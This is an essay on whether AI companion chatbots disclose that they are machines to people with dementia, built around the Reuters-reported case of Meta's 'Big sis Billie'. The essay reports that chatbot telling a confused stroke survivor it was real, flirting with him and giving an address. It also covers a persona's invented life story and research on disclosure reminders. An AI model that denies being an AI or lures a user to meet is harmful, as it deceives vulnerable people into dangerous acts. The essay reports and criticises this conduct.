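Before each of Maureen's calls, a carer told her that the voice belonged to a computer. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, had no such help because his family did not know he was talking to a chatbot. When he asked the chatbot whether it was real, it told him that it was, and in March 2025 he died after setting out to meet it. Horwitz (2025) reconstructed the case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using the chat transcript and the family's account.

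### What Wongbandue saw and what the chatbot told him

Wongbandue had a stroke in 2017. He recovered physically, but his family say he never regained the concentration he needed to cook, even at home. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, had booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away, so nobody had established whether he had dementia.

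Apart from his family, his main social life was on Facebook, where he messaged friends in Thailand late at night. "Big sis Billie", a persona created by Facebook's owner, Meta, appeared in the same inbox as those friends. His first message to it was the letter "T", apparently a typo.

The chat screen showed him conflicting signs of what Billie was. A line at the top stated that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate, but Billie's first few messages pushed it out of view. The letters "AI" stayed under Billie's name, in smaller type. A blue tick, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, appeared next to the profile picture.

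The whole conversation runs to about a thousand words. Wongbandue at first addressed Billie as a sister, but the chatbot began flirting with him. His messages were often garbled, and he told it that he had had a stroke and was confused. When it said that its love for him was more than sisterly, he suggested that they meet before going any further. It offered to visit him that weekend. He said he would rather go to New York, and it replied that it lived 20 minutes' drive away and could leave the door unlocked. He then asked several times whether Billie was real. "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" the chatbot answered, and when he asked where it lived, it gave him a street address and a door code.

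On 25 March he packed a suitcase. Linda tried to talk him out of going, put their daughter Julie on the telephone, took him on an errand and finally hid his phone. Their son called the police, who said they could not stop him but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. He fell near a car park while hurrying to the station in the dark, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

### Why the labels did not protect him

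The letters "AI" were on the screen when Wongbandue asked whether Billie was real. He may not have noticed them, or may not have known what they meant. When the family opened his phone the next day, Julie recognised the chatbot immediately and said, "Mom, it's an AI." Linda, a retired nurse, replied, "It's a what?" She may have just been shocked, but the label "AI" explains little to anyone who doesn't already know what the letters stand for.

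He may also have noticed the label and wanted to check it, which people normally do by asking. The chatbot's answer was more recent than the opening notice and more personal than the label, and it came from a persona he liked. He had trouble processing information, so the answer would probably have outweighed the label even if he had read both.

Julie thinks her father would probably have given up the idea of a woman waiting in New York if the chatbot had not said it was real. Nobody can know that, and he might have forgotten an honest answer by the next morning. But he was already doubtful, so an honest answer would have come when he was looking for one. The chatbot's false answer removed a doubt that might have kept him at home.

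A chatbot can fail in this way and still comply with a law that requires only notices. Meta's opening line would probably have satisfied a requirement to tell users at the start that they are talking to an AI, and a thousand words of chat can easily fit between reminders three hours apart. Washington State's forthcoming rule against companion chatbots claiming to be human addresses the problem much more directly.

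### What Meta allowed, and what it changed

Meta's written standards for its chatbots, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. Horwitz found nothing in them that restricted chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. The standards also did not require chatbots to give accurate information. According to BOOM, an Indian news and fact-checking site, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist approved the standards.

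In Meta's defence, the document sets the outer limit of what staff should accept, and it states that the replies it describes are not necessarily ideal or even preferable. But Meta's staff had thought about that limit in detail and still allowed a claim to be human.

Fortune (2025) describes another Meta persona that, like Billie, had an invented life story. "Grandpa Brian" introduced itself to the CNN journalist Allison Morrow as a retired entrepreneur born in Harlem in 1938. When questioned, it said it was based on a real man called Brian and 99 other people, and only later said that the story was made up. A journalist can keep questioning a chatbot until it drops a story like this, but a person with a poor memory may not remember the first version well enough to notice that the second is different.

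After Reuters asked about the standards in August 2025, Meta removed passages that allowed chatbots to flirt with children and said it was revising the document. At that point it had not changed the provisions that let chatbots give adults false information or engage them in romantic role play. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Billie was still suggesting dates to a Reuters reporter, and Meta's personas were still telling users they were real people.

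In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford University worries that policymakers will focus on age checks for children even though many adults are also vulnerable. Meta's first changes fit that worry, since none of them would have helped Wongbandue.

### What other AI companies tell their models to say

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is a public document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Under the October 2025 version, the assistant should not pretend to be human or to have feelings, and it should not tell white lies. In one example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, and the unacceptable reply is that she surely will if he is sorry. OpenAI comments that the model has decided to lie to reduce the user's anxiety. A therapeutic lie is also told to reduce anxiety,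 so by default an OpenAI model should not tell Sandra that her mother is on her way.

The assistant may still answer pleasantries naturally. If a user who feels sad asks how it is doing, OpenAI approves of the assistant saying that it is "chugging along as always" but would rather hear about the user. OpenAI rejects "Me too", which pretends to a feeling, and also a stiff statement that the assistant is a language model without feelings. However, a pleasantry is allowed only if it is unlikely to make the user think the model is human. "Chugging along" is harmless to most people, but a woman who already believes that a young lady phones her could easily take it as confirmation.

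Developers, the companies that build products on OpenAI's models, can override these default rules with explicit instructions. In the Model Spec's example, a developer names its chatbot Fred and does not want users to know that it runs on GPT-4. If a user asks about GPT-4, the chatbot may reply that it isn't sure and is "just a bot named Fred". This reply conceals which model Fred runs on but still tells the user that Fred is a bot.

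A persona alone does not permit more than that, because a developer cannot implicitly override the rule against lying. A developer who tells the model to play a caring older sister has not told it to deny being a machine. But the October text does not clearly say that the model must refuse if a developer writes, "Tell users you are human." It warns instead that misleading people may break OpenAI's usage policies. The company can then act against the developer's account, though perhaps too late for someone who is already packing.

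OpenAI makes a stronger promise about its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, where customisation should not override rules of this rank. It adds that users can always go to those products for a transparent experience. That option is reasonable for a user who suspects that another chatbot is hiding something, but it doesn't help one who thinks she is talking to a friend.

Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, a company that deploys Claude may give it another name and personality, but Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The company cannot override this rule. The constitution also rules out white lies.

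Written rules don't guarantee behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. A care home considering a talking companion should therefore test it. Staff can ask "Are you real?" in the first minute and again after half an hour of friendly chat, in both clear and broken sentences. They can also invite it to tea to see whether it answers as if it could come. They should repeat the test after each major update, because the supplier may have changed the underlying model.

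### Whether a confused question is sincere

The word "sincere" in Anthropic's rule allows for role-play. If a user asks a chatbot to play a detective and then, as part of the story, asks whether the detective is human, the user wouldn't want an explanation of language models.

One could argue that a very confused person's question is not sincere either. A woman who believes it is 1962 and asks a voice on the telephone whether it is real cannot be asking whether it is an AI, because she doesn't know that AI callers exist. If she asks ten times in an hour, she may want comfort more than information. On this view, the AI should respond to her anxiety without mentioning what it is.

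The argument is right that she may need comfort, but wrong that her question isn't sincere. A question is sincere if the person wants a true answer and is likely to rely on it. Confusion doesn't change either of these, and she may rely on the answer more than other people would because she has fewer ways to check it. A reply can also be both truthful and comforting.

Her confusion makes it harder to know what she is asking. "Are you real?" can mean "Are you a person?", but someone who has had fraudulent calls may mean "Are you honest?" A person with Lewy body dementia, who sometimes sees things that are not there, may want to know whether anybody else can hear the voice. Wongbandue seems to have wanted to know whether a woman would be there when he arrived. "I'm a computer program, and there is no woman in New York" would have answered that question, while he would have learned almost nothing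 from "I'm a real AI", even though it was true.

When it is unclear whether someone is playing, the chatbot should assume that they are not. Wrongly treating the question as sincere interrupts a story for a moment, which is less harmful than the false belief it can leave in place, just before the person acts on it, by wrongly treating the question as play. The exception is a game that the user set up in the same conversation and plainly still remembers. Wongbandue had not set one up, and Horwitz reports that he never expressed a wish for romantic role play. He had also told the chatbot he was confused, so it had enough information to take his question seriously.

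A rule about direct questions doesn't help people who never ask one. The resident who invites her caller for Christmas doesn't doubt that the caller is human, so she is more mistaken than someone who wonders. The European Commission's guidelines are better on this point because under them a system should also identify itself when the conversation suggests that the person is confused.

### What older people want from a talking companion

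The available evidence mostly suggests that older people don't prefer a companion that passes for human, but it comes from people who could follow the explanation. If older people did prefer such a companion, an honest answer would deprive them of something they want.

Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026) reports a study at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. In the study, 140 people aged 60 to 89 talked with Ami Chat, a spoken chatbot with a cartoon avatar of a warm-hearted Singaporean woman, and then completed a survey. Participants were more inclined to use it if they felt confident with the technology, if its responses felt genuine, and if the exchange felt like talking to a friend. Those who saw it as more human-like were less inclined to use it. All participants lived in the community, and the article does not describe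 any as having dementia.

The headline overstates the result. Everyone used the same chatbot, so the researchers compared people with different impressions of it, and no one chose between an honest companion and one that pretended to be human. People who are uneasy about chatbots in general might both find Ami Chat eerily human and not want to use it. In this study, "authenticity" also meant that the replies felt genuine and responsive, which a chatbot could achieve while lying about what it is. Still, the study is some evidence against the assumption that older people will want a companion only if it seems human.

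The study also found that people who rated their own health as worse were more interested in using the chatbot, and the researchers linked this mainly to low life satisfaction and trouble concentrating. This matters in dementia care because the people most attracted to such a companion may include some who are more likely to miss an explanation of what it is.

Most respondents to the survey by Berridge and colleagues likewise disliked the idea of being left to believe that a companion was human, though they were only imagining that they had dementia. The two studies give a company little reason to assume that an older customer would welcome the pretence.

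*AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026) describes CareCall, a Korean service in which a large language model makes check-in calls to socially isolated people. Researchers interviewed 34 users, operators and developers and found that the calls eased loneliness. This finding doesn't show whether users knew that a machine was calling or whether some took it for a person. Socially isolated people also don't necessarily have dementia, although the separate CareCall study that Chan and colleagues reviewed did include people with dementia. Services that already call thousands of people could learn much more by having a human call a sample of users each month and ask, "Who is it that calls you?"

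### Three questions and some possible answers

In the table, a resident with moderate dementia asks an AI caller the first two questions and asks a care worker holding a robot cat the third. The wording is invented and untested.

| What she asks | False answer | Blunt answer | Truthful answer that attends to the feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you a real girl? I'd like you to come for Christmas." | "Of course I am! I'd love to come." | "No. I am an AI and cannot attend." | "That's a kind invitation. I'm a computer, not a girl, so I can't come. Who do you like to have with you at Christmas?" |
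| "Do you miss me when I don't pick up?" | "Terribly! I was worried about you." | "I am a language model. I do not have feelings." | "I'm a computer, so I'm not sitting waiting for you. You never need to stay in for me. Have you been missing somebody?" |
| "Is he alive?" | "Yes, and he's been looking for you all morning." | "No, it's a toy. It runs on batteries." | "He's a robot cat. There's a little motor that makes him purr, and he never needs feeding. Did you use to have a cat?" |

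The false answers are the warmest, but each gives her something to worry about later. She may set a place at Christmas for someone who doesn't come, stay home to avoid disappointing a computer, or get up at night to look for the cat.

The blunt answers are honest, and some people would prefer them. A retired engineer may enjoy hearing about the batteries. But "AI" and "language model" are among the words the person asking is least likely to understand, and a refusal with nothing after it can sound like a scolding.

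The replies in the last column respond to what she seems to want, as in validation, but unlike some validating replies they also answer the question. They use the older words "computer" and "robot". Each reply gives one fact about the machine and one practical consequence, such as that the cat needs no food, because the consequence matters to her even if the fact means little. It then gives her something easy to talk about, so that she isn't left with bad news.

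The reply about missing her leaves open whether the machine has feelings. OpenAI tells its models not to make confident claims either way about their own consciousness, and a debate about machine minds would be useless to her. Knowing that the machine is not waiting for her is enough to let her feel free to go out.

Even the honest replies use "I". *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* cites Maeda and Quan-Haase's argument that personal pronouns and affirming language lead people to trust chatbots and see them as agents. A caller could avoid the pronoun by saying "This is a computer talking", which is slightly stiff but might be clearer to someone who keeps forgetting.

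She may not believe the answer, and might say, "Don't be silly, you're a lovely girl." The Model Spec gives an example of handling disagreement. When a user insists that the Earth is flat, the assistant explains why it isn't, and when another user rejects this outright, it stands by the facts without trying to persuade him. An AI caller could similarly say, "It's still a computer, but thank you," and go back to talking about the garden. If she asks again five minutes later, she should get the same answer in the same tone, without being told that she has already asked.

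If the truth upsets her, the machine should acknowledge her distress and offer to fetch or ring a person, but it should not take the truth back. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a similar approach to users who show signs of delusion, which is to acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas. OpenAI wrote this for mental health crises, but it suits dementia fairly well.

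### When someone has to correct the belief

A carer can let many mistakes about a machine pass, such as when a resident tells her neighbour that the girl who rings has a lovely voice. She needs to be corrected when she is about to act on the mistake and could come to harm that is hard to undo. A carer or relative then usually needs to know as well, because the resident may forget or disbelieve the correction.

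The clearest case is when a person proposes to travel to meet the machine. The machine should say at once that it is a computer and that there is nobody to meet, and it should never suggest a meeting itself. Once the person mentions a date, a ticket, a packed bag or an address, it should also alert someone. A vaguer threshold would trigger too many alerts, because people with dementia often talk about going home or going to work, and staff who get five false alerts a day will stop reading them.

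The alert should name the chatbot and explain what the person believes about it. Wongbandue's family knew he was leaving and tried nearly everything they could think of to stop him. Linda suspected a robbery. She could not tell him that his friend was a computer program, because she learned that only after his fall. Had the family known, they could have challenged his belief that his friend was real, though he might still have gone.

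If a person is about to spend money because she misunderstands what the machine is, it should correct her before she pays. She may be buying it a present, paying for longer calls because she thinks it is lonely, or reading out her card number because she thinks it is her niece. The machine should decline the gift or the number and say why. If the money would go to the company that runs the machine, someone outside the company should hear about it, because the company has a financial reason to treat a mistaken payment as generosity, even if her daughter would recognize the mistake.

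Mistakes about medicines can be dangerous within hours. A resident may think the caller is a nurse, or stop her tablets because of something it said. The machine should tell her it is a computer and not a nurse, advise her not to change her medicines until she has spoken to a nurse, and pass the message on the same day, or immediately if she has missed insulin or taken a double dose. Accuracy also matters more when she trusts the speaker as a friend. Meta's standards allowed a chatbot to say that advanced colon cancer "is typically treated by poking the stomach with healing quartz crystals". A woman who might dismiss this claim from a chatbot may cancel an appointment if she believes she heard it from her sister.

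She may also refuse human help because she expects it from the machine. She might, for example, send away the care worker who has come to wash her, saying that the girl on the telephone will do it. If she falls and tells the machine, she may lie on the floor waiting for it to arrive. The machine should first get help, then say, "I can't come to you because I'm a computer, but I've rung Clare and she's on her way." It should say the part about Clare only if it is true.

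Some refusals build up over weeks. For example, she may stop going to lunch because she would rather wait for a call. No single remark justifies an urgent alert, but staff should look at the pattern and probably shorten or move the calls. OpenAI's Model Spec has a section on respecting users' real-world ties, which discourages anything that could add to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. This is a root rule, so developers cannot override it, although they can override the default against lying.

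An alert reduces her privacy, and a person with the capacity to decide is entitled to make an unwise journey or an extravagant gift. She and her family should therefore agree beforehand on what the machine will report and to whom, and it should tell her whenever it sends a report. She also needs to know that the friend is a computer before she decides, so the machine should correct her before deferring to her choice. A general-purpose chatbot without a relative's number can still correct her and ask her to show the conversation to someone she trusts before she leaves or pays.

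Whoever corrects the person should address any obligation they feel as well as the mistaken belief. A man who has promised to visit a friend in New York may accept that the friend is a computer and still feel that he is letting someone down. He needs to hear that nobody is waiting for him and that he has done nothing wrong, and he may need company on the evening he had planned to spend there.

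## How often to repeat the disclosure

A man who has promised to visit a chatbot may accept at six o'clock that nobody is waiting for him, then forget and start packing again half an hour later. Someone then has to decide whether to tell him again, and how often. New York's three-hour rule sets an interval for the average user of a companion app. No trial seems to have tested any interval with people who have dementia, so whoever sets one for them has to reason from research on other questions, such as how long sadness lasts in people who forget its cause.

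### The case for telling people again

A resident who forgets within minutes that her caller is a computer spends most of a long call uninformed, even if the explanation was good. The voice also sounds like a young woman's in every sentence, which weakens the effect of a single notice at the start.

Repeating the disclosure also gives the user more chances to object, because she can turn down a computer's company only while she knows that it is a computer. She may also understand a notice in the morning that meant nothing to her the afternoon before.

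All of this is inference. The closest direct evidence comes from trials of reality orientation classes, which Chiu and colleagues pooled, finding no sign that repeating facts makes people with dementia depressed. But people in a class expect to talk about the date. Someone chatting about roses doesn't expect the voice to break off and announce that it is a computer, and may lose a friend when it does.

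### The argument that reminders fail or hurt

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media at Michigan State University, argue in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* (18 February 2026) that compulsory reminders that users are talking to a chatbot may be useless or harmful. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the article is an opinion paper about chatbot users in general rather than people with dementia. Campos-Castillo explained the reasoning in an interview with Higley (2026), *Ask the expert*.

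Lawmakers hope people will depend less on a chatbot if it keeps reminding them that it isn't human. But Campos-Castillo argues that people who feel close to chatbots mostly know this already and become attached anyway. Tech Policy Press makes a similar point about the "ELIZA effect", people's tendency, first observed in 1966, to credit a program with empathy even when they know it is a machine.

Two large experiments support this point. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested whether a card identifying a chatbot as an AI would make it less persuasive about public policy to 1,500 British adults. The chatbot shifted people's views by about 13 points with or without the card. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a dilemma from their own lives with a chatbot designed to flatter them. A plain AI label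 had no detectable effect on how they saw the chatbot.

But this part of the argument, though good for most adults, is weak for the care home resident who thinks a young lady rings her. Of the British participants who saw no card, 98% already knew that they were talking to an AI, so they had nothing to learn from it. The resident would learn something. Laestadius also limits the claim, in the university's release, to "users who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation", and the resident only answered her phone.

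The British experiment also suggests that a repeated notice is more effective when it gives people a fact they lack and can use. When the card added that the chatbot was trying to persuade people, and how, the chatbot's effect on their views fell by 6.8 points, or roughly half. For someone with dementia, a useful fact might be that the caller can't visit her or that the office reads what she says.

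Campos-Castillo also worries that reminders could increase dependence. People may tell a machine things they would not tell a neighbour, because they expect it not to judge them, and confiding tends to strengthen attachment. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a user who had credited a chatbot with keeping her alive and later told it she felt "really guilty" for not spending more time with it. Her case fits the link between confiding and dependence, but it doesn't show that reminders make anyone confide more. A resident who learns that the office reads her calls could just as easily confide less.

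For dementia, the most important concern is that reminders may cause sadness. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) found that users often swing between treating a chatbot as a partner and as "just a machine", and struggle to reconcile what they feel with what they know. Campos-Castillo worries most about isolated people, whose only company may be the chatbot. In the worst case, a user might think of suicide as a way to "join" the chatbot. Campos-Castillo adds that two teenagers who died had regularly talked to chatbots, and both had repeatedly written "I will shift", a phrase from an online community about moving to alternate realities. Campos-Castillo says it is unclear whether interest in such communities led to risky chatbot use or outside stress and mental health problems drove both.

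Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think some reminders may be useful, and they call for research on wording and timing before legislators require them. That is sensible, but a care home has to decide how often to repeat the disclosure before that research is done.

### Feelings that outlast the memory

Experiments at the University of Iowa suggest that a painful reminder can harm someone even if they soon forget it.

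Feinstein, Duff and Tranel's *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia* (2010) studied people who could form almost no new memories because of damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. According to National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade*, five such patients and five people without brain damage watched film clips about loss and death. Five to ten minutes later, the patients recalled a handful of details at most, while the others recalled six to eight times as many. Yet all five patients still felt the emotion about half an hour after the films. One, who had cried for several minutes, remembered no details afterwards but stayed sad for well over half an hour.

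Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel (2014), in *Feelings without memory in Alzheimer disease*, repeated the procedure with 17 people who had probable Alzheimer's disease and 17 healthy people of similar age, sex and education. The patients' sadness also outlasted their memory of the films. Neuroskeptic, in *The Memory Fades, The Emotion Remains*, reports that four patients could not recall any facts about the sad films. All four were still sad after the memory test, and three were still sad at 30 minutes.

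Participants who remembered less also tended to stay sad for longer (a correlation with a magnitude of 0.37). Guzmán-Vélez and colleagues suggest that people who can't find the reason for a bad feeling keep searching for it, which prolongs the feeling. This is plausible, but the correlation combines patients with healthy people, so it may only reflect other differences between the two groups. The researcher Merel Kindt told National Geographic that the team behind the 2010 study could have checked by telling participants why they felt sad. That experiment would help carers decide whether to explain a low mood or just offer comfort.

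Even a short experience can leave a feeling that outlasts the memory of it. In *Hooked on a Feeling*, Reschke-Hernández, Belfi and colleagues (2020) replaced the 18 minutes of film with four and a half minutes of sad music that the participants had chosen themselves. Twenty participants had Alzheimer's disease, nearly all with very mild or mild cases, and 19 were healthy. Across both groups, sadness rose by about 18 points on a 100-point scale and was still 13 points above its starting level at the last rating, 20 to 25 minutes after the music. Seven of the people with Alzheimer's disease could not recall any of the pieces after five minutes, and three of them did not remember hearing music at all. Five of the seven still reported markedly more sadness at the end.

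When the researchers asked people who had forgotten the music why they felt as they did, one answered, "I think my dog died." Another was worried about the future. Anyone who judges reminders by residents' complaints could therefore miss the distress the reminders cause. A woman upset by a telephone notice at two o'clock may tell the nurse twenty minutes later that she misses her sister, and nobody will connect her sadness to the notice.

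These studies are small, and most participants with Alzheimer's disease had milder impairment than many care home residents. The researchers stopped asking after the last rating, so the sadness may have continued. But happiness lasted too. In the music study, it was still 14 points above its starting level at the last rating, so a resident may benefit from a pleasant call even after she has forgotten it.

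### Whether "I am a robot" hurts like news of a death

The Iowa researchers chose films and music to make people sad. Their results show that distress can outlast its cause, but they don't show that disclosure causes distress.

When Sandra hears that her mother is dead, she learns that she has lost someone she loves. Someone who hears "I'm a computer" loses only a belief about the speaker, which is often a very small loss. Hanne, in the Danish nursing home, laughed when she heard that the cat ran on batteries. In the experiment with the flattering chatbot, even labels that warned about the flattery did not make people feel less understood or cared for. But Petra's pleasure in the robot dog seemed to vanish when another resident asked about its batteries, so even a mild remark can spoil someone's enjoyment.

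The notice is closer to a bereavement when the person thinks of the machine as a friend. From her point of view, she loses a friend, and she may also feel foolish for having been taken in. If she forgets, the next notice is news to her again. Carers raise the same objection to telling Sandra about her mother every morning.

The cases differ in two ways, though. Sandra's attachment to her mother is eighty years old, whereas the attachment to the caller grew during the calls, partly because nobody corrected the mistake. Using a plainly artificial voice from the first day might have prevented much of the later hurt. Staff also can't bring back Sandra's mother, but they can offer a visit from a person to a woman who has lost the friend she imagined the caller to be.

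The best guide to how often to repeat the disclosure is how the person reacts the first few times. If she says "Well I never!" and carries on talking, staff can tell her again the next day. If she cries, they should stop relying on spoken reminders and find another way to keep her from mistaking the AI for a human.

### What repetition can teach

Some people with dementia who forget a notice they have only heard can learn a new fact if they practise recalling it. The usual method is spaced retrieval, which the American psychologist Cameron Camp adapted for dementia in the late 1980s.

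A carer might start by saying, "The four o'clock call is from a computer. Who is the four o'clock call from?" The resident answers, "A computer." The carer asks again after 30 seconds, then after one, two, four and eight minutes, with ordinary conversation in between. If the resident gets it wrong, the carer gives the answer, has her repeat it, and returns to the last interval at which she answered correctly. People with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease have used this method to learn names, and habits such as checking a calendar, and have kept them for days or weeks. The method probably works because it relies on a habit-like kind of learning that the disease damages later than memory for events.

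Spaced retrieval requires the listener to produce the answer, so a notice that plays every few minutes doesn't count. A resident could learn to say "a computer" when asked about the four o'clock call without understanding what that means, and still buy the caller a Christmas present. So the carer also needs to practise questions with the resident about what the answer implies, such as "Can the caller come to tea?" There seems to be no published trial of spaced retrieval for this purpose, but it is worth trying with someone who enjoys the practice and doesn't experience it as a test.

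Repetition can also mislead people. In *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005) showed 32 adults aged 71 to 86 and 32 aged 18 to 25 health claims such as "Aspirin destroys tooth enamel", each followed by the word "true" or "false". Participants saw some claims once and others three times. Either 30 minutes or three days later, they had to say which claims were true. The table shows how often they misremembered a "false" claim as true.

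| Group and delay | After one warning | After three warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Older adults, 30 minutes | 28% | 17% |
| Older adults, three days | 28% | 40% |
| Younger adults, three days | 24% | 14% |

Three warnings that a claim was false helped the older adults half an hour later but misled them after three days. Skurnik and colleagues' explanation is that repeating a warning makes the claim feel familiar and also strengthens the memory that it was called false, but in older people the memory of the warning fades faster than the familiarity. They then tend to believe the claim, as people generally do with familiar claims.

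The timing of the correction mattered too. In a second experiment, some participants saw a claim twice without being told whether it was true, and learned it was false only when they saw it a third time. Twenty minutes later, the older adults called 35% of these claims true, compared with 24% of the claims they had seen just once. An AI caller that chats like a young woman for two weeks before anyone explains that it is an AI may create a similar problem.

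None of these participants had dementia, and each older adult took the test at only one delay, so the 40% figure comes from about 16 people. Later research is mostly reassuring. Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017), in *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, tested corrections of common myths, and their second experiment included 124 older adults. People over 65 were worse at retaining a correction. But Lewandowsky writes on Shaping Tomorrow's World that the team did not find that repeating a myth while correcting it made people believe it more. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, also failed to reproduce such a backfire.

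These studies differ slightly from Skurnik's. As Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Qualifying the Familiarity Backfire Effect* explains, Swire's team compared belief after a correction with belief before it, whereas Skurnik compared three warnings with one. Three warnings could therefore be worse than one even if both are better than none. Still, the later results make it unlikely that honest reminders commonly lead people to believe what the reminders deny.

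Swire and colleagues found that affirming a fact changed beliefs more durably than denying a myth. The difference held over one week but not over three. A notice should therefore say "This is a computer" rather than "This is not a girl", because a listener who catches or remembers only part of the second sentence may be left with "girl". New York's reminder that the user is not communicating with a human uses the weaker, negative form.

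People also stop noticing messages they hear often. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of live risk warnings for chatbot users, cites research showing that people pay less and less attention to repeated security warnings and that interruptions increase stress. It recommends saving warnings for consequential matters. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) adds that people may take a routine disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the system more.

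Someone who forgets every notice can probably still get used to them, even though each one seems new to her. People can get used to a sound without remembering hearing it before, much as they can grow fond of a robot over sessions they don't recall. A resident might therefore learn to ignore the chime before a notice without remembering any notice. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### A worked example

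As a hypothetical example, suppose a woman talks to an AI companion without a break, and after each notice she remembers for 5 minutes that it is a computer. With a notice every 180 minutes, she would remember this for 5 of every 180 minutes, or just under 3% of the time. She would need 12 notices an hour to remember it all the time. If one notice in four upset her for 10 minutes, three notices an hour would upset her, for a total of 30 minutes.

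Lengthening the interval between notices reduces her distress only by reducing the time she knows she is talking to an AI. Each notice gives her 5 minutes of knowing and causes, on average, 2.5 minutes of distress (a quarter of 10 minutes). That two-to-one ratio is the same whether the notices come every five minutes or every three hours.

More generally, let r be the number of minutes she remembers a notice, p the chance that it upsets her, and d the number of minutes an upset lasts. Each notice gives her, on average, r/(p × d) minutes of knowing per minute of distress. This ratio doesn't depend on the interval between notices, as long as she forgets each one before the next.

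| She remembers for | Notices that upset her | Each upset lasts | Notices an hour to cover everything | Distress an hour | Minutes of knowing per minute of distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 in 4 | 10 minutes | 12 | 30 minutes | 2 |
| 5 minutes | 1 in 4 | 20 minutes | 12 | 60 minutes | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 1 in 50 | 10 minutes | 12 | 2.4 minutes | 25 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 10 | 20 minutes | 2 | 4 minutes | 15 |
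| 60 minutes | 1 in 4 | 10 minutes | 1 | 2.5 minutes | 24 |

The distress column adds up the length of every upset, though some would overlap. If the upsets fall at random and each minute is counted once, the first two figures drop to about 26 and 41 minutes. The second row matters because the sadness in the Iowa studies lasted at least 20 minutes. With upsets that long, full coverage would leave this woman distressed for most of the hour.

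Repeating the disclosure is clearly worthwhile in the last three rows, where she either rarely minds or remembers it for longer. In the first two rows, it depends on how much knowing benefits her at the time. If a minute of distress is k times as bad as a minute of knowing is good, a notice is worthwhile when r is greater than k × p × d. In the first row, that means k has to be below 2. While she is chatting about her roses, knowing that the listener is a computer does very little for her, so k is probably far above 2 and the companion should not repeat the notice. If she is about to read out her bank card number, five minutes of knowing could save her a month's pension, so the notice is worth giving even if it is certain to upset her.

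The example assumes that she talks all day. On a call as short as Talking Buddy's, one notice at the start is enough for someone who can remember it for five minutes.

Real memory also fades gradually instead of stopping at five minutes, and a person who is already upset may react worse to the next notice. The model leaves out the annoyance of interruptions and the chance that she misses a notice. Ignoring gradual fading could make frequent reminders look better or worse than they are, but the other simplifications make them look better.

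### Choosing a schedule

Fixed intervals are easy to program and easy for a regulator to check, and they don't require software that can interpret the conversation. They suit someone who has long conversations, remembers a notice for half an hour or more and isn't bothered by it. If someone forgets within minutes, notices spaced far enough apart to be tolerable will leave her uninformed most of the time.

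A standing cue avoids this problem because nobody has to remember it. If the voice sounds artificial in every sentence, she can notice this at any time, and it doesn't interrupt the conversation. But she still has to interpret the cue, and one woman mothered the robot Sanne despite its hard shell. Someone with poor hearing may also struggle to follow a harsh mechanical voice. The voice should therefore be clear and slow but obviously synthetic, without breaths, giggles or hesitations.

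Every system should disclose that it is an AI when asked. Disclosing on request doesn't upset people who haven't raised the subject, and it reaches people when they are paying attention. But some people never ask, so the system should also identify itself when the conversation suggests confusion, as the European Commission advises.

Disclosure before consequential choices puts the notice where it is most useful in the example. It also suits users with short memories, since five minutes is long enough to put a bank card away. It works less well when the user acts long after making the choice. A man may agree at noon that there is nobody in New York and pack his bag at six, so the system has to tell him again at six or tell somebody who will be there. The method also depends on the system detecting the choice, so software that misses the words "I've bought you a ticket" gives no notice.

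For most people who forget quickly, a reasonable starting point is an obviously synthetic voice, one plain sentence at the start of each call, a truthful answer whenever they ask or seem confused, and a correction before they spend money, travel, change their medicines or refuse help. Reminders in the middle of a conversation are the last measure to add, for people who talk for a long time and take them calmly. Where the law requires a timed reminder, the company must still give it, but can use a short sentence in the same tone as the rest of the conversation.

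If disclosure severely distresses someone, the home should look for a person to call her instead. When she cries each time she learns that the caller is a computer, and then forgets, repeating the notice more often will hurt her, but repeating it less often will leave her deceived about something she evidently cares about.

### Checking whether it works

Staff first need to know how long she remembers the disclosure. They can ask her, "Who was that on the telephone?" five minutes after a call on one day and half an hour after a call on another. They shouldn't ask both times on the same day, because answering the first time is practice and could make her memory look better than it usually is.

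They should note her mood before the call and again about 10 and 30 minutes after the notice. Checking only right afterwards would miss sadness that builds up, and asking her what is wrong would miss sadness she blames on something else. If possible, whoever rates her mood should not know whether she heard a notice that day.

A fair comparison changes one thing at a time. The caller might use the synthetic voice alone for two weeks, add the opening sentence for the next two, and then go back to the voice alone. If her mood drops only in the middle period, the sentence is probably responsible. If it drops and stays down, staff should look for another cause, such as an infection or a quarrel with a neighbour.

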